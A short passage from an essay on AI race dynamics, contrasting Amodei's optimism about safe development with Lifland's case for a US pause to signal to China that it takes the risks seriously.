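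Amodei is more optimistic that companies can build AI safely, and has written that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this. But he also insists that authoritarian states must not win the race. These writers disagree about how much to slow down, but they all see reasons for a careful developer to stay ahead if others keep racing, and each developer may think it is the careful one.

A country that becomes more worried may keep racing until it learns that its rival is worried too. Lifland wants a pause partly because the United States, by giving up some of its progress, could show China that it takes the danger seriously.
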